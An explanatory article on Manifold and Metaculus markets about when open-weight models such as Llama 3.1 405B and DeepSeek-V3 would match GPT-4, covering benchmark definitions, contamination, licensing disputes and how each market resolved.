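# Manifold markets on when open-weight models would match GPT-4

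## GPT-4, open-weight models and how a Manifold market works

GPT-4 is a large language model that OpenAI released on 14 March 2023. Customers could send it text and get text back, but OpenAI kept the model's weights (the numbers a model learns in training, which determine how it behaves) on its own servers. Meta and some other developers released open-weight models, whose weights people can download. From 2023, users of Manifold, a website where people bet play money on future events, ran markets on when one of these models would match GPT-4.

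Part of the interest came from the fact that a developer cannot take back a model's weights or control their use once others have copies. A company that runs a model on its own machines can filter requests, ban a customer or turn the model off, as OpenAI did with the first version of GPT-4 on 26 March 2026, according to *Deprecations*, its list of retired models. This worry motivated Manifold's *Will any open-source model achieve GPT-4 level performance on MMLU through 2024?*, whose creator, mattt, told traders that the spirit of the question was "focused on malicious use and proliferation potential". Another user, Daniel Kokotajlo, replied that this made it much the same as his own market on whether a model at least as good as GPT-4 would be available for download by the end of 2024, and mattt agreed.

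### Which GPT-4?

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) contains many test scores but very little about how the company built the model. Citing competition and safety, OpenAI withheld the model's size, hardware, training compute and the make-up of its training data. Rivals therefore had no published method to copy, and traders had to compare open models with GPT-4 by what they could do, since they could not compare their sizes.

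That comparison needed a fixed version of GPT-4, but OpenAI kept changing the model. OpenAI told developers in its launch announcement, *GPT-4*, that the name "gpt-4" would always point to its current recommended version. Anyone who wanted the March 2023 model had to request "gpt-4-0314". Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's *Changelog*. The June 2023 date comes from Willison (2023), a programmer who wrote about that update the day it was released.

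| Date | Version | Common name |
|---|---|---|
| 14 March 2023 | gpt-4-0314 | the original GPT-4 |
| 13 June 2023 | gpt-4-0613 | GPT-4 |
| 6 November 2023 | gpt-4-1106-preview | GPT-4 Turbo |
| 25 January 2024 | gpt-4-0125-preview | GPT-4 Turbo |
| 9 April 2024 | gpt-4-turbo-2024-04-09 | GPT-4 Turbo with Vision |
| 13 May 2024 | gpt-4o-2024-05-13 | GPT-4o |
| 6 August 2024 | gpt-4o-2024-08-06 | GPT-4o |

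Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) examined the first of these updates in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, comparing the March and June versions on seven kinds of task, including math problems, code and medical licensing questions. They found that results could differ greatly between the two. The March version told prime numbers from composite ones with 84% accuracy, and the later June version did worse.

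GPT-4 Turbo was a larger step, which OpenAI presented as "the next generation of this model", more capable than GPT-4 and a third of the price for input text. In January 2024 the company added a second self-updating model name, this one for Turbo, as CIO Dive reported. In April it gave paying ChatGPT users the latest Turbo version, according to SiliconANGLE (2024). Someone who said that spring that an open model was "not as good as GPT-4" could have been comparing it with any of several GPT-4 models.

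The later GPT-4o shared part of GPT-4's name but was a newly trained model. OpenAI's *Hello GPT‑4o* (2024) reported that it matched GPT-4 Turbo on English text and code. On at least one test, the choice of version made little difference to the score an open-weight model had to match. GPT-4o scored 87.2% on the multiple-choice exam MMLU, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new multimodal GPT-4 omni combines text, vision and audio*, against 86.4% for the original GPT-4. Epoch AI, a research group, combines many tests into one index. Its page *GPT-4o (May 2024)* ranks GPT-4o first of 56 models at its release and 169th of 248 by mid-2026.

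OpenAI set 23 October 2026 as the shutdown date for the June 2023 version, the April 2024 Turbo and the first GPT-4o, and 14 January 2027 for the remaining GPT-4o versions. Ordinary developers can no longer run the original GPT-4 on new tests, so anyone checking the markets' outcomes has to compare models with it using scores recorded while it was in service.

### Open-weight models and open source

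When GPT-4 appeared, the best-known open-weight model was Llama, which Meta had offered to researchers a few weeks earlier. OpenAI's technical report compares GPT-4 with the best outside language model on each of seven tests. Llama was the best outside model on one of them, a test of common sense called HellaSwag, where it scored 84.2% to GPT-4's 95.3%. On MMLU, the best outside model without special tuning for the test was Google's U-PaLM, at 70.7%, so Llama could have scored no higher than that and was at least 15 points behind GPT-4.

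Meta followed in July 2023 with Llama 2, under terms that let most businesses use it. Closed models remained far ahead. The investor Tunguz (2026) describes their lead in 2023 as enormous, based on ratings from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on models' answers.

People often called the Llama models "open source", and many of the Manifold markets used that phrase. In software it has a stricter meaning. The Open Source Initiative, a non-profit organization, maintains a list of conditions called the Open Source Definition, and a license that meets them must let anyone use, change and pass on the program for any purpose. Meta's license does not go that far. The point came up in the comments on Manifold's *What will the highest elo of an open-source model on chatbot arena* (2024), where one trader pasted in an analysis of the license for Llama 3.3, a later model, that OpenAI's o1-preview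 had written. Two of the terms matter most:

- A company with more than 700 million monthly users when the model came out must ask Meta for a separate license, which Meta may refuse. The Open Source Definition forbids discrimination against persons or groups.
- Every user must follow Meta's acceptable-use policy. The definition forbids limits on the field in which people use a program, so a ban on, say, military use would break it.

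The analysis also lists a rule that the name of any model built on Llama must begin with "Llama". The analysis is a chatbot's reading of a legal text and deserves some caution, especially since the chatbot had not seen the acceptable-use policy. The user cap alone settles the point, though, and the trader who first raised the question had already reached the same conclusion from it.

A market's creator could ignore all this, and the creators of the MMLU and Chatbot Arena markets did. mattt, who created the MMLU market, counted a model as open source if people outside the organization could get the weights, even if they were released only for research or were stolen by hackers and shared by torrent. This definition suits a question about misuse, because a license doesn't stop criminals. Tetraspace, who created the Arena market, required that a random member of the public be able to download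 the weights legally and publish the outputs. A leak of GPT-4 itself would therefore have met mattt's definition but not Tetraspace's. Both had in mind what is better called an "open-weight" model, meaning one whose weights people can download, whatever the license says and whether or not the developer has published the training code and data.

### Betting with mana

Austin Chen and the brothers James and Stephen Grugett founded Manifold in December 2021. Users trade in mana (Ṁ), which they can't convert to cash. New users currently get Ṁ1,000 free, according to Manifold's FAQ. According to an older version, new users got Ṁ500, and users could convert their winnings into charitable donations at Ṁ100 to the dollar.

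In a yes-or-no market, traders buy YES or NO shares. Each share pays Ṁ1 if its side is right and nothing otherwise. If YES shares cost Ṁ0.30, a trader who thinks the chance is 50% expects to get back Ṁ0.50 per share, a profit of Ṁ0.20, and has a reason to buy, which pushes the price up. A trader who thinks the chance is 10% has a reason to buy NO, which pushes the YES price down. The price settles where neither side expects to gain much from further trading, so people read a price of Ṁ0.30 as a 30% probability.

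The reliability of such a number depends on who is trading. A program called a market maker always offers to trade, using a pool of mana that initially comes from the fee for creating the market. When the pool is small, one modest bet can move the price a lot. Manifold's record on related questions was mixed. In *How well did Manifold predict GPT-4?*, an employee of the site recalled that the market on whether Microsoft's new Bing chatbot was secretly GPT-4 had stayed around 50–60%, even though it was. Traders also grew steadily more confident that GPT-4 would solve a trick version of the Monty Hall probability puzzle, but it failed.

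Anyone can write a question on Manifold, and its creator normally decides the outcome. Co-founder James Grugett listed both features among the main differences from older prediction sites, where a central team chose the questions and worked hard to make the criteria objective. Manifold creators may use personal judgment, settle a market at a percentage between YES and NO, and bet in their own markets. These rules quickly led to many questions about GPT-4, and they let each creator decide what "as good as" meant, sometimes after trading had begun.

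Manifold's guidance asks moderators to correct a result when everyone agrees that it breaks the market's own criteria, and to leave it alone when the creator's reading is defensible, "even if poorly". If a creator has gone quiet and the outcome is obvious, a moderator may settle the market. If the outcome is unclear, moderators should first try to reach the creator. If that fails, three moderators must agree on one reading, and if they cannot, they resolve the market N/A.

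Resolving a market N/A cancels it without settling whether an open model had matched GPT-4. Traders get their stakes back, and anyone who sold shares at a profit has to return the profit, which can leave their account balance negative. Creators could cancel markets this way in the site's early days, according to Manifold's *Market details*, but under the current FAQ only moderators and staff can.

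### MMLU, AlpacaEval and Chatbot Arena

Most attempts to pin down "as good as GPT-4" came back to one of three measures.

MMLU is an exam of about 14,000 multiple-choice questions in 57 academic and professional subjects. Each question has four options, so guessing scores about 25%. OpenAI reported 86.4% for GPT-4, against 70.0% for its predecessor GPT-3.5. The 86.4% is a five-shot score, which means the model sees five example questions with answers before each question and then picks a letter. Some developers prefer to report a zero-shot score with chain of thought, in which the model sees no examples but writes out its reasoning before it answers. The same model can get different scores under the two procedures, so a rival that scores 87% with chain of thought has not necessarily beaten GPT-4's five-shot 86.4%.

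OpenAI measured the 86.4% on the base model, before the training on human feedback that turned it into a product. This probably matters little, since OpenAI found that the base model and the trained model did equally well on average on the multiple-choice parts of other exams. Chance matters more for models that score near the threshold. If the questions are treated as a random sample, the standard error on a score of 86.4% is about 0.3 percentage points, so a model could pass or miss the threshold by that much through luck.

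A more serious problem is contamination, which means that test questions end up in a model's training data. One trader commented on mattt's market that somebody had "technically" met the bar already, and linked to a demonstration by LMSYS, the research group behind Chatbot Arena, in which contaminated data let a model with only 13 billion parameters match GPT-4. Contamination can also be accidental. OpenAI found that parts of another test, BIG-bench, had got into GPT-4's training data, and left that test out of its results.

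AlpacaEval is meant to measure how well a model follows instructions, where there is no single right answer to check. The tested model and a reference model respond to the same instructions, and a third model judges which response to each instruction is better. The score is the share of comparisons that the tested model wins. The method is cheap and fast, but the score depends partly on the judge's preferences and on the choice of reference model, so two AlpacaEval scores are comparable only if they used the same judge and reference model.

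Chatbot Arena uses people as judges. A visitor types a question, gets answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. The site turns the votes into ratings with a method borrowed from chess, usually called Elo after its inventor. As Tunguz describes it, each model starts at 1000 and gains more for beating a strong opponent than a weak one. Only the gap between two ratings has a meaning, and it predicts how often the higher-rated model will win:

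expected win rate = 1 / (1 + 10^(−gap/400))

The formula gives an expected win rate of 50% for models with equal ratings, 64% for a model rated 100 points higher than its opponent, and 91% for one rated 400 points higher. On 24 May 2024, when Tetraspace wrote the Arena market, GPT-4o led the table at 1287, and the best open-weight model, Llama 3 70B, was 84 points behind at 1203. Since 84/400 is 0.21 and 10^(−0.21) is about 0.617, GPT-4o's expected win rate against Llama 3 70B was 1/1.617, or about 62%.

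These votes record which answer people preferred in open-ended chat, and Tunguz cautions that they do not measure reasoning or coding. Even a clear lead in the votes can be hard to notice in ordinary use. If GPT-4o beats Llama 3 by 62% to 38%, someone who compared them on three questions would prefer Llama overall nearly one time in three.

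## How the markets written in 2023 and early 2024 defined parity

In June 2023, three months after OpenAI released GPT-4, no open-weight model came close to matching it. According to LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena Leaderboard Week 8* (2023), the best open-weight model, Guanaco-65B, scored 62.1% on MMLU, 24 points below GPT-4. GPT-4 had an Arena rating of 1227, and the highest-rated open-weight model had 1065. At that gap, GPT-4 should win about 72% of votes between the two.

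In August a rumor spread that Meta planned to make Llama 3 as good as GPT-4 and keep it free. According to The Decoder's *Meta plans to take on GPT-4 with a rumored Llama 3*, Jason Wei, an engineer at OpenAI, overheard this at a social event organized by Meta, along with a claim that Meta had enough computing power to train Llama 3 and Llama 4. Meta had announced nothing, and The Decoder warned that what Wei heard could be wrong. GPT-4 probably combined 16 expert networks of about 111 billion parameters each, a more complex design than Llama 2's, so Llama 3 might take Meta longer than the five months between its first two Llamas.

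On 25 August, Metaculus, a site where people submit probabilities instead of betting, opened a question on whether a non-proprietary model would be in the Arena's top five on 30 September. The 103 forecasters ended at 1%, and the question resolved NO (Metaculus, *Will a non-proprietary LLM be in the top 5*, 2023). A place in the top five was much easier to reach than parity. Guanaco-33B had the fifth-highest rating in LMSYS's June table and was still 162 points behind GPT-4.

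By December the best open models had roughly reached the level of GPT-4's predecessor, GPT-3.5. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023), an update of 7 December, reported that the gap was narrowing and that two new open models, Tulu-2-DPO-70B and Yi-34B-Chat, were close to GPT-3.5. The business professor Ethan Mollick concluded that month that the AI genie was out of the bottle. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replied that this was true of "3.5-level AI", and that "4-level AI" would presumably follow in 2024. He explained in *AI 44 Copyright Confrontation* that he was not very alarmed by the prospect, because he thought open developers were well behind the major labs and that the existence of better proprietary models should make people worry less about the open ones.

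Lambert (2024), in *Where 2024's "open GPT4" can't match OpenAI's*, also expected an open model to match GPT-4's published scores that year. Lambert, a researcher who worked on training open models, wrote on 5 January that doing so by March or April, a year after GPT-4's release, would be a huge achievement. But he distinguished a model's scores "on paper" from its usefulness. He thought a model as useful as GPT-4 was still a long way off, because OpenAI had trained GPT-4 extensively on human feedback and open developers were far behind in that kind of training. He was comparing open models with the original GPT-4, and noted that GPT-4 Turbo was already a step ahead of it, especially on Chatbot Arena.

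In his AI predictions for Forbes, Rob Toews was more doubtful about open models in general, and a trader copied his argument into Manifold's *The most advanced closed models will continue to outperform*. The French company Mistral had promised an open GPT-4-level model for 2024, but Toews pointed out that it would arrive more than a year after GPT-4, when OpenAI might well have something better. He also doubted that anyone would pay to build the very best model and then give it away. Llama 2 had reportedly cost Meta about $20 million, whereas some observers put the cost of GPT-5 at around $2 billion. His prediction compared open models with the best closed model of the day, so it could come true even if an open model matched GPT-4.

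As late as 8 March 2024, none of the several new models Willison counted as contenders with GPT-4 had downloadable weights.

Seven Manifold markets let people bet on these expectations, each with its own test of parity. The stored copies don't include opening dates, but the wording of two markets suggests roughly how old they are.

### Fixed benchmark scores

The simplest test was in mattt's market on Manifold, which required an open-source model to score at least 86.4% on MMLU by the end of 2024. This threshold would stay the same even if a later version of GPT-4 scored higher, so there was no question of which version to use. The market was also easy to check, because developers usually publish an MMLU score when they release a model.

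mattt did not specify how many example questions a model could be given, whether it could write out its reasoning before answering, or whether a score reported by its developer would count. He linked to a leaderboard of open models but did not require the score to appear there.

mattt was clearer than most about openness, ruling that research-only weights counted. The eight highest-ranked downloadable models in LMSYS's June 2023 table all had licenses that barred commercial use, so requiring an open-source software license would have excluded all of them.

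A user called tk combined three tests and limited the question to one developer. Under the terms of Manifold's *Will Meta release an open source language model that outperforms GPT-4*, which had 22 traders, a Meta model needed a higher average than GPT-4 by the end of 2024 on these benchmarks:

| Benchmark | What it tests | GPT-4's score |
|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | common sense, by choosing how a passage continues | 95.3% |
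| MMLU | knowledge of 57 subjects | 86.4% |
| ARC | school science questions | 96.3% |

tk's market required a Meta model to beat GPT-4's average of 92.7% across the three tests, but not to win on each one. A model with 85% on MMLU, for example, could pass if it averaged more than 96.5% on the other two, even though it would miss the 86.4% on MMLU that mattt's market required. A model that just reached 86.4% on MMLU would satisfy mattt's market but fail tk's if it was weak on HellaSwag.

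The average also required all three scores, and tk had no rule for a missing one. This mattered later because Meta did not report a HellaSwag score for the model tk used to settle the market. The terms specified "few-shot" scores, with worked examples, for HellaSwag and MMLU, but did not specify a method for ARC or define "open source".

### Training on the test

The contaminated model that one trader said had "technically" met mattt's bar came from an experiment that LMSYS researchers published in November 2023.

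In *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* (2023), researchers had a language model paraphrase a benchmark's questions or translate them into another language. They then trained Llama 2 13B, a small open model, on the reworded questions and tested it on the originals. It scored 85.9% on MMLU. Vicuna-13B, an ordinary open model of the same size, had scored 52.1% in LMSYS's June table. *Catch me if you can!*, by Yang, Chiang and colleagues, also announced GPT-4-level results on a set of math problems and a coding test.

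The small model was still less capable than GPT-4. It had learned the content of the test from reworded questions, which worked nearly as well as training on the exact ones would have.

The usual checks did not catch the trick. As Arena's *LLM Decontaminator* explains, developers mostly rely on two of them:

- **N-gram overlap** is a search for runs of words that appear in both the training data and the test. The developers of GPT-4, PaLM and Llama 2 all used it. A paraphrase breaks up the runs, and a translation removes them entirely.
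- **Embedding similarity** converts each text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and flags pairs of texts whose numbers are close. On MMLU's high school US history questions, this method had trouble telling a paraphrased test question from a different question on the same subject. A strict setting would therefore flag innocent study material, and a loose one would miss the copies.

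Yang and colleagues also followed OpenAI's own decontamination method and found no evidence of contamination in their deliberately contaminated model.

The trader on mattt's market asked whether it would resolve YES only if there was "no evidence of data contamination". A developer could have satisfied that rule by rewording the test questions and not disclosing it. mattt's replies addressed stolen and research-only weights but not this question. The trader was also slightly wrong about the terms, because the LMSYS model scored 85.9%, half a point below the 86.4% that mattt required.

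Lambert thought that open weights make it harder to get away with training on a test, because outsiders can examine the model and tend to find out. He argued that closed companies have more of an incentive to cheat this way. This offers some reassurance about a famous model from a large company, which many people will try for themselves, but less about an obscure model with one impressive score. Under mattt's terms, any open model could settle the market.

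### An automatic judge

For Manifold's *Will an open-source LLM beat or match GPT-4*, a user with the display name "Elon" chose AlpacaEval, a test in which a language model judges other models' answers. An open model had to beat GPT-4's win rate or come within 1% of it by 1 January 2025, "using any evaluator". The market would also resolve YES if OpenAI open-sourced GPT-4.

The phrase about evaluators made the test considerably easier, because it gave an open model several chances to pass. Suppose GPT-4 and an open model have win rates of 95% and 90% under one evaluator, and 88% and 87.5% under another. The open model is within 1% of GPT-4 only under the second evaluator, but the terms required only one such result.

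Traders were more concerned about which version of GPT-4 counted. One asked "Which GPT-4?" and another asked whether GPT-4o was included, but neither got an answer. A third, who had just bought Ṁ500 of YES, thought Nvidia's open-weight model Nemotron should settle the market, "assuming this means original GPT-4". The market's price therefore depended both on how good traders expected open models to become and on which version they expected the creator to pick.

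An open model could also match GPT-4's AlpacaEval score well before it reached parity in Lambert's second sense, usefulness. Open developers had recently adopted direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers and takes little compute. Lambert credited it with raising open models' AlpacaEval scores, but called it only a starting point for making them as useful as GPT-4.

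### Users' votes

FedorShabashev's Manifold market, *Will an Open Source Large Language Model Surpass GPT-4 in Elo Rating*, compared the highest Chatbot Arena rating of an open-source model with GPT-4's rating at the end of 2024. Scores on other benchmarks, such as MMLU, did not count. The market had 40 traders by September 2024.

The Arena avoids much of the contamination problem because it has no fixed list of questions for a developer to copy. It also rates each version of GPT-4 separately, so here too a trader asked which version counted. FedorShabashev replied, "Any of them". The natural reading is that an open model had to beat only the lowest-rated version, but "any" could also mean that it had to beat every version. The second reading would be much harder to satisfy, because GPT-4o was much stronger than the original GPT-4.

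FedorShabashev's market required no minimum lead. A one-point advantage would have been enough, although it corresponds to an expected win rate of 50.1%, a difference nobody could notice in use. The terms first called for ratings as of 31 December, then for the last leaderboard update by 20 December, so an open model released between those dates could have passed on one and failed on the other. The terms again left "open source" undefined.

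### Judgment

Other creators thought a single test was too narrow. In JonEzeiza's market, *When will an open-source LLM be released with a better performance*, eight traders bet on periods from the third quarter of 2023 to 2026. The first period suggests the market opened before October 2023. JonEzeiza recognized that the standard for "better" changes as researchers replace their benchmarks, and so required an open model to match or beat GPT-4 on at least three benchmarks that were reasonably standard at the time and fairly general.

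Tests of a narrow skill such as math or coding did not count. This was sensible because, by August 2023, a version of Llama 2 that Meta had tuned for programming could match GPT-4 on one coding test, depending on how it was measured, according to The Decoder. But JonEzeiza set no limit on how many benchmarks a model could lose, so a model that beat GPT-4 on three general tests and lost on seven would pass. Under the market's wording, Manifold, not the creator, would decide which tests were standard.

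JonEzeiza required a model's code and weights to be available, under any license, but was less clear about which version of GPT-4 the question meant. One trader told JonEzeiza that if it meant GPT-4-0314, several open models were already better.

Daniel Kokotajlo's market was titled "GPT4 or better model available for download by EOY 2024?" A reader of *AI 44 Copyright Confrontation* linked to it in reply to Mowshowitz's prediction. The title makes downloading the test of openness, which avoids the argument about licenses, but it specifies no benchmark or version of GPT-4. Kokotajlo thought the market was much the same as mattt's, which is reasonable if MMLU is a good guide to overall ability. Lambert's essay gives a reason to doubt that it is, since Lambert expected open models to match GPT-4's scores before they matched its usefulness.

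Metaculus had a very similar question, *Will a large language model (LLM) that is at least as capable*, which opened on 28 September 2023 and attracted more than 100 forecasters. It specified the "original GPT-4" in its title and required the model to be "widely available for download" before 2025. This wording settled the point that Manifold's traders kept asking about. A looser Metaculus question, *Will there be an open-source LLM with the capabilities of GPT 4*, allowed until 2027 for such a model to appear and had 63 forecasters.

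MarlonK wrote the most demanding terms, and they caused the most trouble. The market, Manifold's *Will an open source model beat GPT-4 in 2024?*, had 73 traders, the most of any whose count is known. MarlonK set three conditions:

1. The model had to outperform "GPT-4(-1106)" on at least X major benchmarks, with X to be specified later.
2. The AI research community had to agree that the model was superior, as shown by papers, independent benchmark reports or notable acknowledgments from industry.
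3. The model had to be verifiably open source, with its codebase freely available to the public.

The first condition refers to GPT-4 Turbo, a harder target than the original GPT-4, so the market dates from November 2023 or later. The second condition refers to "GPT-4" without specifying a version. MarlonK never specified X or how many researchers make a consensus.

The traders argued mostly about the third condition. One asked whether "open source" meant the Open Source Initiative's definition or just "available". Another asked whether a torrent containing only weights would count, since Mistral had released a model that way. A trader named dp was advised that it should not, because nobody can run a model from the weights alone. Taken literally, though, MarlonK's condition required a developer to publish the code and did not mention weights, so one trader recommended requiring them too.

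It was also unclear what counted as a language model's codebase. One trader pointed out that Meta had published training code, and that the code for running its models had always been open. The same trader argued that if the codebase included the training data, the market would always resolve NO, because copyright prevents companies from publishing that data. Others thought that Llama 3.1 405B, Meta's largest model in 2024, failed the condition even if the data wasn't required.

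MarlonK appeared to be inactive and did not settle the argument. One trader wondered whether the market was "just a bet on how this question will get answered". Another thought the case for NO was strong but hedged in case Manifold's moderators read the terms differently. The market resolved N/A.

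## Which models met which test in 2024, and how the markets were settled

At the start of 2024, the best open-weight models were well behind GPT-4 in Chatbot Arena's ratings. Alibaba's Qwen1.5-72B took the lead among open models in February and entered the top ten, but it was only level with Mistral Medium, a closed model that had just caught up with Anthropic's Claude. LMSYS announced these results on X, and the social media tracker LunarCrush has copies of the posts.

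### Command R+ and Llama 3 70B

Two months later an open model, Command R+, matched the original GPT-4 on the Arena. The Canadian company Cohere had released it in early April, and it reached sixth place on 9 April. LMSYS described it as "matching GPT-4-0314 level" based on more than 13,000 votes. Willison, in *Command R+ now ranked 6th on the LMSYS Chatbot Arena*, added that it was beating one of the GPT-4s. He probably meant the June 2023 version, since LMSYS had described Command R+ as matching the March version.

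If beating "any" version of GPT-4 was enough for FedorShabashev's market, Command R+ had already done it in April. The lead may have been small, but the market required no minimum. With 13,000 votes against evenly matched opponents, chance alone could move a rating by about six points either way. Cohere's license was a bigger problem, because it barred commercial use and the market's terms didn't define "open source".

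Meta released Llama 3 70B on 18 April. By 24 May it was the top open model, though still 84 points behind the new GPT-4o. It had overtaken Command R+, so it had probably passed the original GPT-4 as well.

On MMLU, the same model fell about seven points short of GPT-4's 86.4%. Its base version scored 79.5% with five example questions, according to the *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) by Alibaba's Qwen Team. A trader in FedorShabashev's market could therefore reasonably think an open-weight model had matched GPT-4, while a trader in mattt's could not.

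### Llama 3.1 405B and the 86.4% threshold

On 23 July Meta released Llama 3.1 405B, which had almost six times as many parameters. Meta's Llama Team reported in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) that the finished chat model scored 87.3% on MMLU with five examples, and 88.6% with no examples when it wrote out its reasoning. Both scores passed mattt's threshold, and the first came from a five-example test, like OpenAI's.

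The two tests still differed, because OpenAI had measured GPT-4 before its chat training, while Meta's 87.3% came from a model that had already been through chat training. The base version of 405B scored 85.2% in the Qwen Team's table and 84.4% when the Chinese company DeepSeek ran the test for its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). Meta's base model therefore scored one or two points below GPT-4's.

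| Model | Release | Base model, five examples | Chat model, five examples | Chat model, no examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (original) | March 2023 | 86.4% | – | – |
| GPT-4 Turbo (0125), tested by Meta | January 2024 | – | 85.1% | 85.4% |
| Llama 3 70B | April 2024 | 79.5% | – | – |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 23 July 2024 | 84.4–85.2% | 87.3% | 88.6% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | September 2024 | 85.0–86.1% | – | 85.3% |
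| DeepSeek-V3 | 26 December 2024 | 87.1% | – | 88.5% |

In Meta's report, the Llama Team called all its July models "Llama 3" to save space. The report's "Llama 3 70B", which scored 83.6% and 86.0%, is therefore the July update, not the model Meta released in April.

mattt's terms didn't distinguish between base and chat models, so 405B met them. Meta's own tests suggest how arbitrary the threshold was. They put the January 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo at 85.1% with five examples, which means that a newer and generally stronger GPT-4 would have failed a test named after GPT-4.

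The results were less close outside MMLU. Of the 16 rows of test results in Meta's summary table, 405B beat that version of GPT-4 Turbo in 14, tied in one, and lost in one, which tested finding several facts hidden in a long text. Meta was testing its own model, but the margins were often large. On GPQA, a set of hard science questions, 405B scored 51.1% to GPT-4 Turbo's 41.4%.

The next day Mistral released the weights of Mistral Large 2. In *Mistral Large 2*, Willison called it the second GPT-4-class open-weight model in two days. It had 123 billion parameters, less than a third as many as 405B, and scored higher than 405B on code and math in Mistral's own tests. The license allowed only research and non-commercial use.

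### Qwen2.5, Nemotron and DeepSeek-V3

Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B, released in September, came closest to the MMLU threshold without passing it. In the Qwen Team's test, the base model scored 86.1% with five examples in the prompt, 0.3 points short. That gap is about one standard error, and DeepSeek treats scores no more than 0.3 points apart as equal. But DeepSeek's own test gave the model 85.0%, which suggests that differences in how laboratories run MMLU can change a score by more than 0.3 points.

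The Qwen Team had also removed training text that overlapped heavily with test questions. Its filter dropped any passage that shared a sequence of at least 13 tokens (words or parts of words) with a test question, if that sequence made up at least 60% of the shorter of the two texts. Yang and colleagues had shown that paraphrased questions can get past this kind of filter.

In October Nvidia released Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B, a retrained version of Meta's 70B model. On 19 November a trader in Tetraspace's market reported that it had the highest Arena rating of any open model, 1269. OpenAI's newest version of GPT-4o led the Arena with 1366 on 5 December, according to a question on the public forecasting site Good Judgment Open, *Which organization's large language model (LLM) will be ranked first* (2024). Open models had passed the original GPT-4, but the gap between the best open model and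 the best GPT-4 had grown from 84 points in May to about 97. With that gap, OpenAI's model would be expected to win 64% of votes between the two.

Epoch AI's *DeepSeek-V3* dates the model's release to 26 December. Willison, in *deepseek-ai/DeepSeek-V3-Base*, found the weights online before DeepSeek had announced anything. The base model scored 87.1% on MMLU with five examples, against 84.4% for 405B and 85.0% for Qwen2.5-72B in the same tests. Of the models in the table above, it was the first whose base version beat GPT-4's 86.4%. An open model therefore passed mattt's threshold with five days to spare on a strict comparison, and with five months to spare on the looser one.

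DeepSeek's report also gives results for AlpacaEval, the test "Elon" had chosen. On version 2.0, the September release of DeepSeek-V2.5, an earlier open model, won 50.5% of comparisons, GPT-4o won 51.1%, and DeepSeek-V3 won 70.0%. DeepSeek-V2.5 was therefore within the 1% that the market allowed, even if "GPT-4" meant GPT-4o.

In *Things we learned about LLMs in 2024*, Willison (2024) counted 70 models from 18 organizations that ranked above the original GPT-4 on the Arena by 31 December. The list mixes open and closed models, but several of the companies on it had released weights, including Meta, Alibaba, Mistral, Nvidia, Cohere and DeepSeek. Willison also ran Llama 3.3 70B, released in December, on a 2023 laptop and considered it GPT-4 class. mattt's market was about misuse, and a model that runs on a laptop may matter more for misuse than 405B, which needs a server.

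None of the models that decided these markets met the Open Source Definition, so a market creator who insisted on it could have rejected every model in the table below. Cohere and Mistral barred commercial use, and Meta's license included a user cap, which also applied to Nvidia's version of Llama. Alibaba released Qwen2.5-72B under its own license, but released most of the smaller Qwen2.5 models under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source license. The largest of those, with 32 billion parameters, scored 83.3% on MMLU.

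### How the markets ended

| Market | First model to pass its test | Last known status |
|---|---|---|
| FedorShabashev: Arena rating | Command R+, April 2024, if any one version of GPT-4 counts | Open in September 2024 |
| mattt: 86.4% on MMLU | Llama 3.1 405B, July 2024 | Open in the stored copy |
| Daniel Kokotajlo: as good as GPT-4 and downloadable | Probably Llama 3.1 405B, July 2024 | Not found |
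| JonEzeiza: three general benchmarks | Llama 3.1 405B, July 2024 | Open on 10 July 2025 |
| "Elon": AlpacaEval | DeepSeek-V2.5, September 2024, at the latest | Open on 10 January 2025 |
| tk: average of three tests, Meta only | None clearly; tk accepted Llama 3.1 405B | YES, 3 January 2025 |
| MarlonK: several benchmarks, expert consensus, public code | Impossible to tell | N/A, 9 May 2025 |

tk settled first, and explained the decision in the comments on Manifold. Llama 3.1 405B had scored 88.6% on MMLU and 96.9% on ARC, both above GPT-4. Meta hadn't published a HellaSwag score, and tk found no reliable one from anyone else for the chat model, probably, tk thought, because HellaSwag questions had leaked into training data. tk therefore left that test out, pointed to 405B's higher Arena rating as further support, and resolved the market YES.

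On the two remaining tests the sum favors Meta:

- Llama 3.1 405B: (88.6 + 96.9) / 2 = 92.75
- GPT-4: (86.4 + 96.3) / 2 = 91.35

The MMLU scores came from different procedures. The 88.6% was for answers with written-out reasoning, but tk's terms called for examples in the prompt. With Meta's five-example score of 87.3%, 405B's average is 92.1, still ahead of GPT-4.

The missing HellaSwag score matters more. GPT-4's three scores add up to 278.0 and 405B's two add up to 185.5, so 405B needed more than 92.5% on HellaSwag to win on the market's original terms. DeepSeek had just measured the base version of 405B at 89.2%. With that figure, 405B's average would have been 91.6 against GPT-4's 92.7, and the market should have resolved NO. The chat model might have scored higher than the base model, but it would have needed to gain over three points. tk's conclusion that 405B was better than GPT-4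 overall is easy to defend, but it is harder to justify as a basis for resolving the market, because the rule was about the average of three particular tests.

Only one commenter objected after the result, arguing on different grounds that 405B was "not open source, just open weights". Someone replied that authoritative sources disagreed. The stakes were small, as the most successful trader made Ṁ136.

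MarlonK's market, which had Ṁ24,000 of trading, took much longer to settle. Manifold gives its resolution date as 9 May without a year. The year must be 2025, because the market was still trading on 10 January 2025, when it appeared in a list of related questions beside JonEzeiza's, and the copy showing the result dates from February 2026. The argument over the word "codebase" therefore stayed unsettled for four months after the deadline.

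405B probably performed well enough, since it had beaten a later GPT-4 Turbo than the one MarlonK specified on nearly every test Meta ran. A Manifold moderator, commenting as an ordinary trader, couldn't see why others weren't betting the price down, given the strong case for NO. One trader then offered Ṁ2,000 on NO at 35%. The market eventually resolved N/A, so traders who had been right about the models won nothing. Nobody explained the resolution in the comments, but it fits Manifold's guidance for disputed markets whose creator has left.

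JonEzeiza's market failed in the opposite way. The answer was fairly clear, but nobody recorded it. 405B beat even GPT-4 Turbo on the three general benchmarks needed: MMLU, MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU) and IFEval (a test of following instructions). That points to the second half of 2024, to which traders had given an 88% probability. But a later copy from Manifold shows that the market was still open on 10 July 2025. It was up to Manifold to settle the market, and with eight traders there may have been little pressure to do so.

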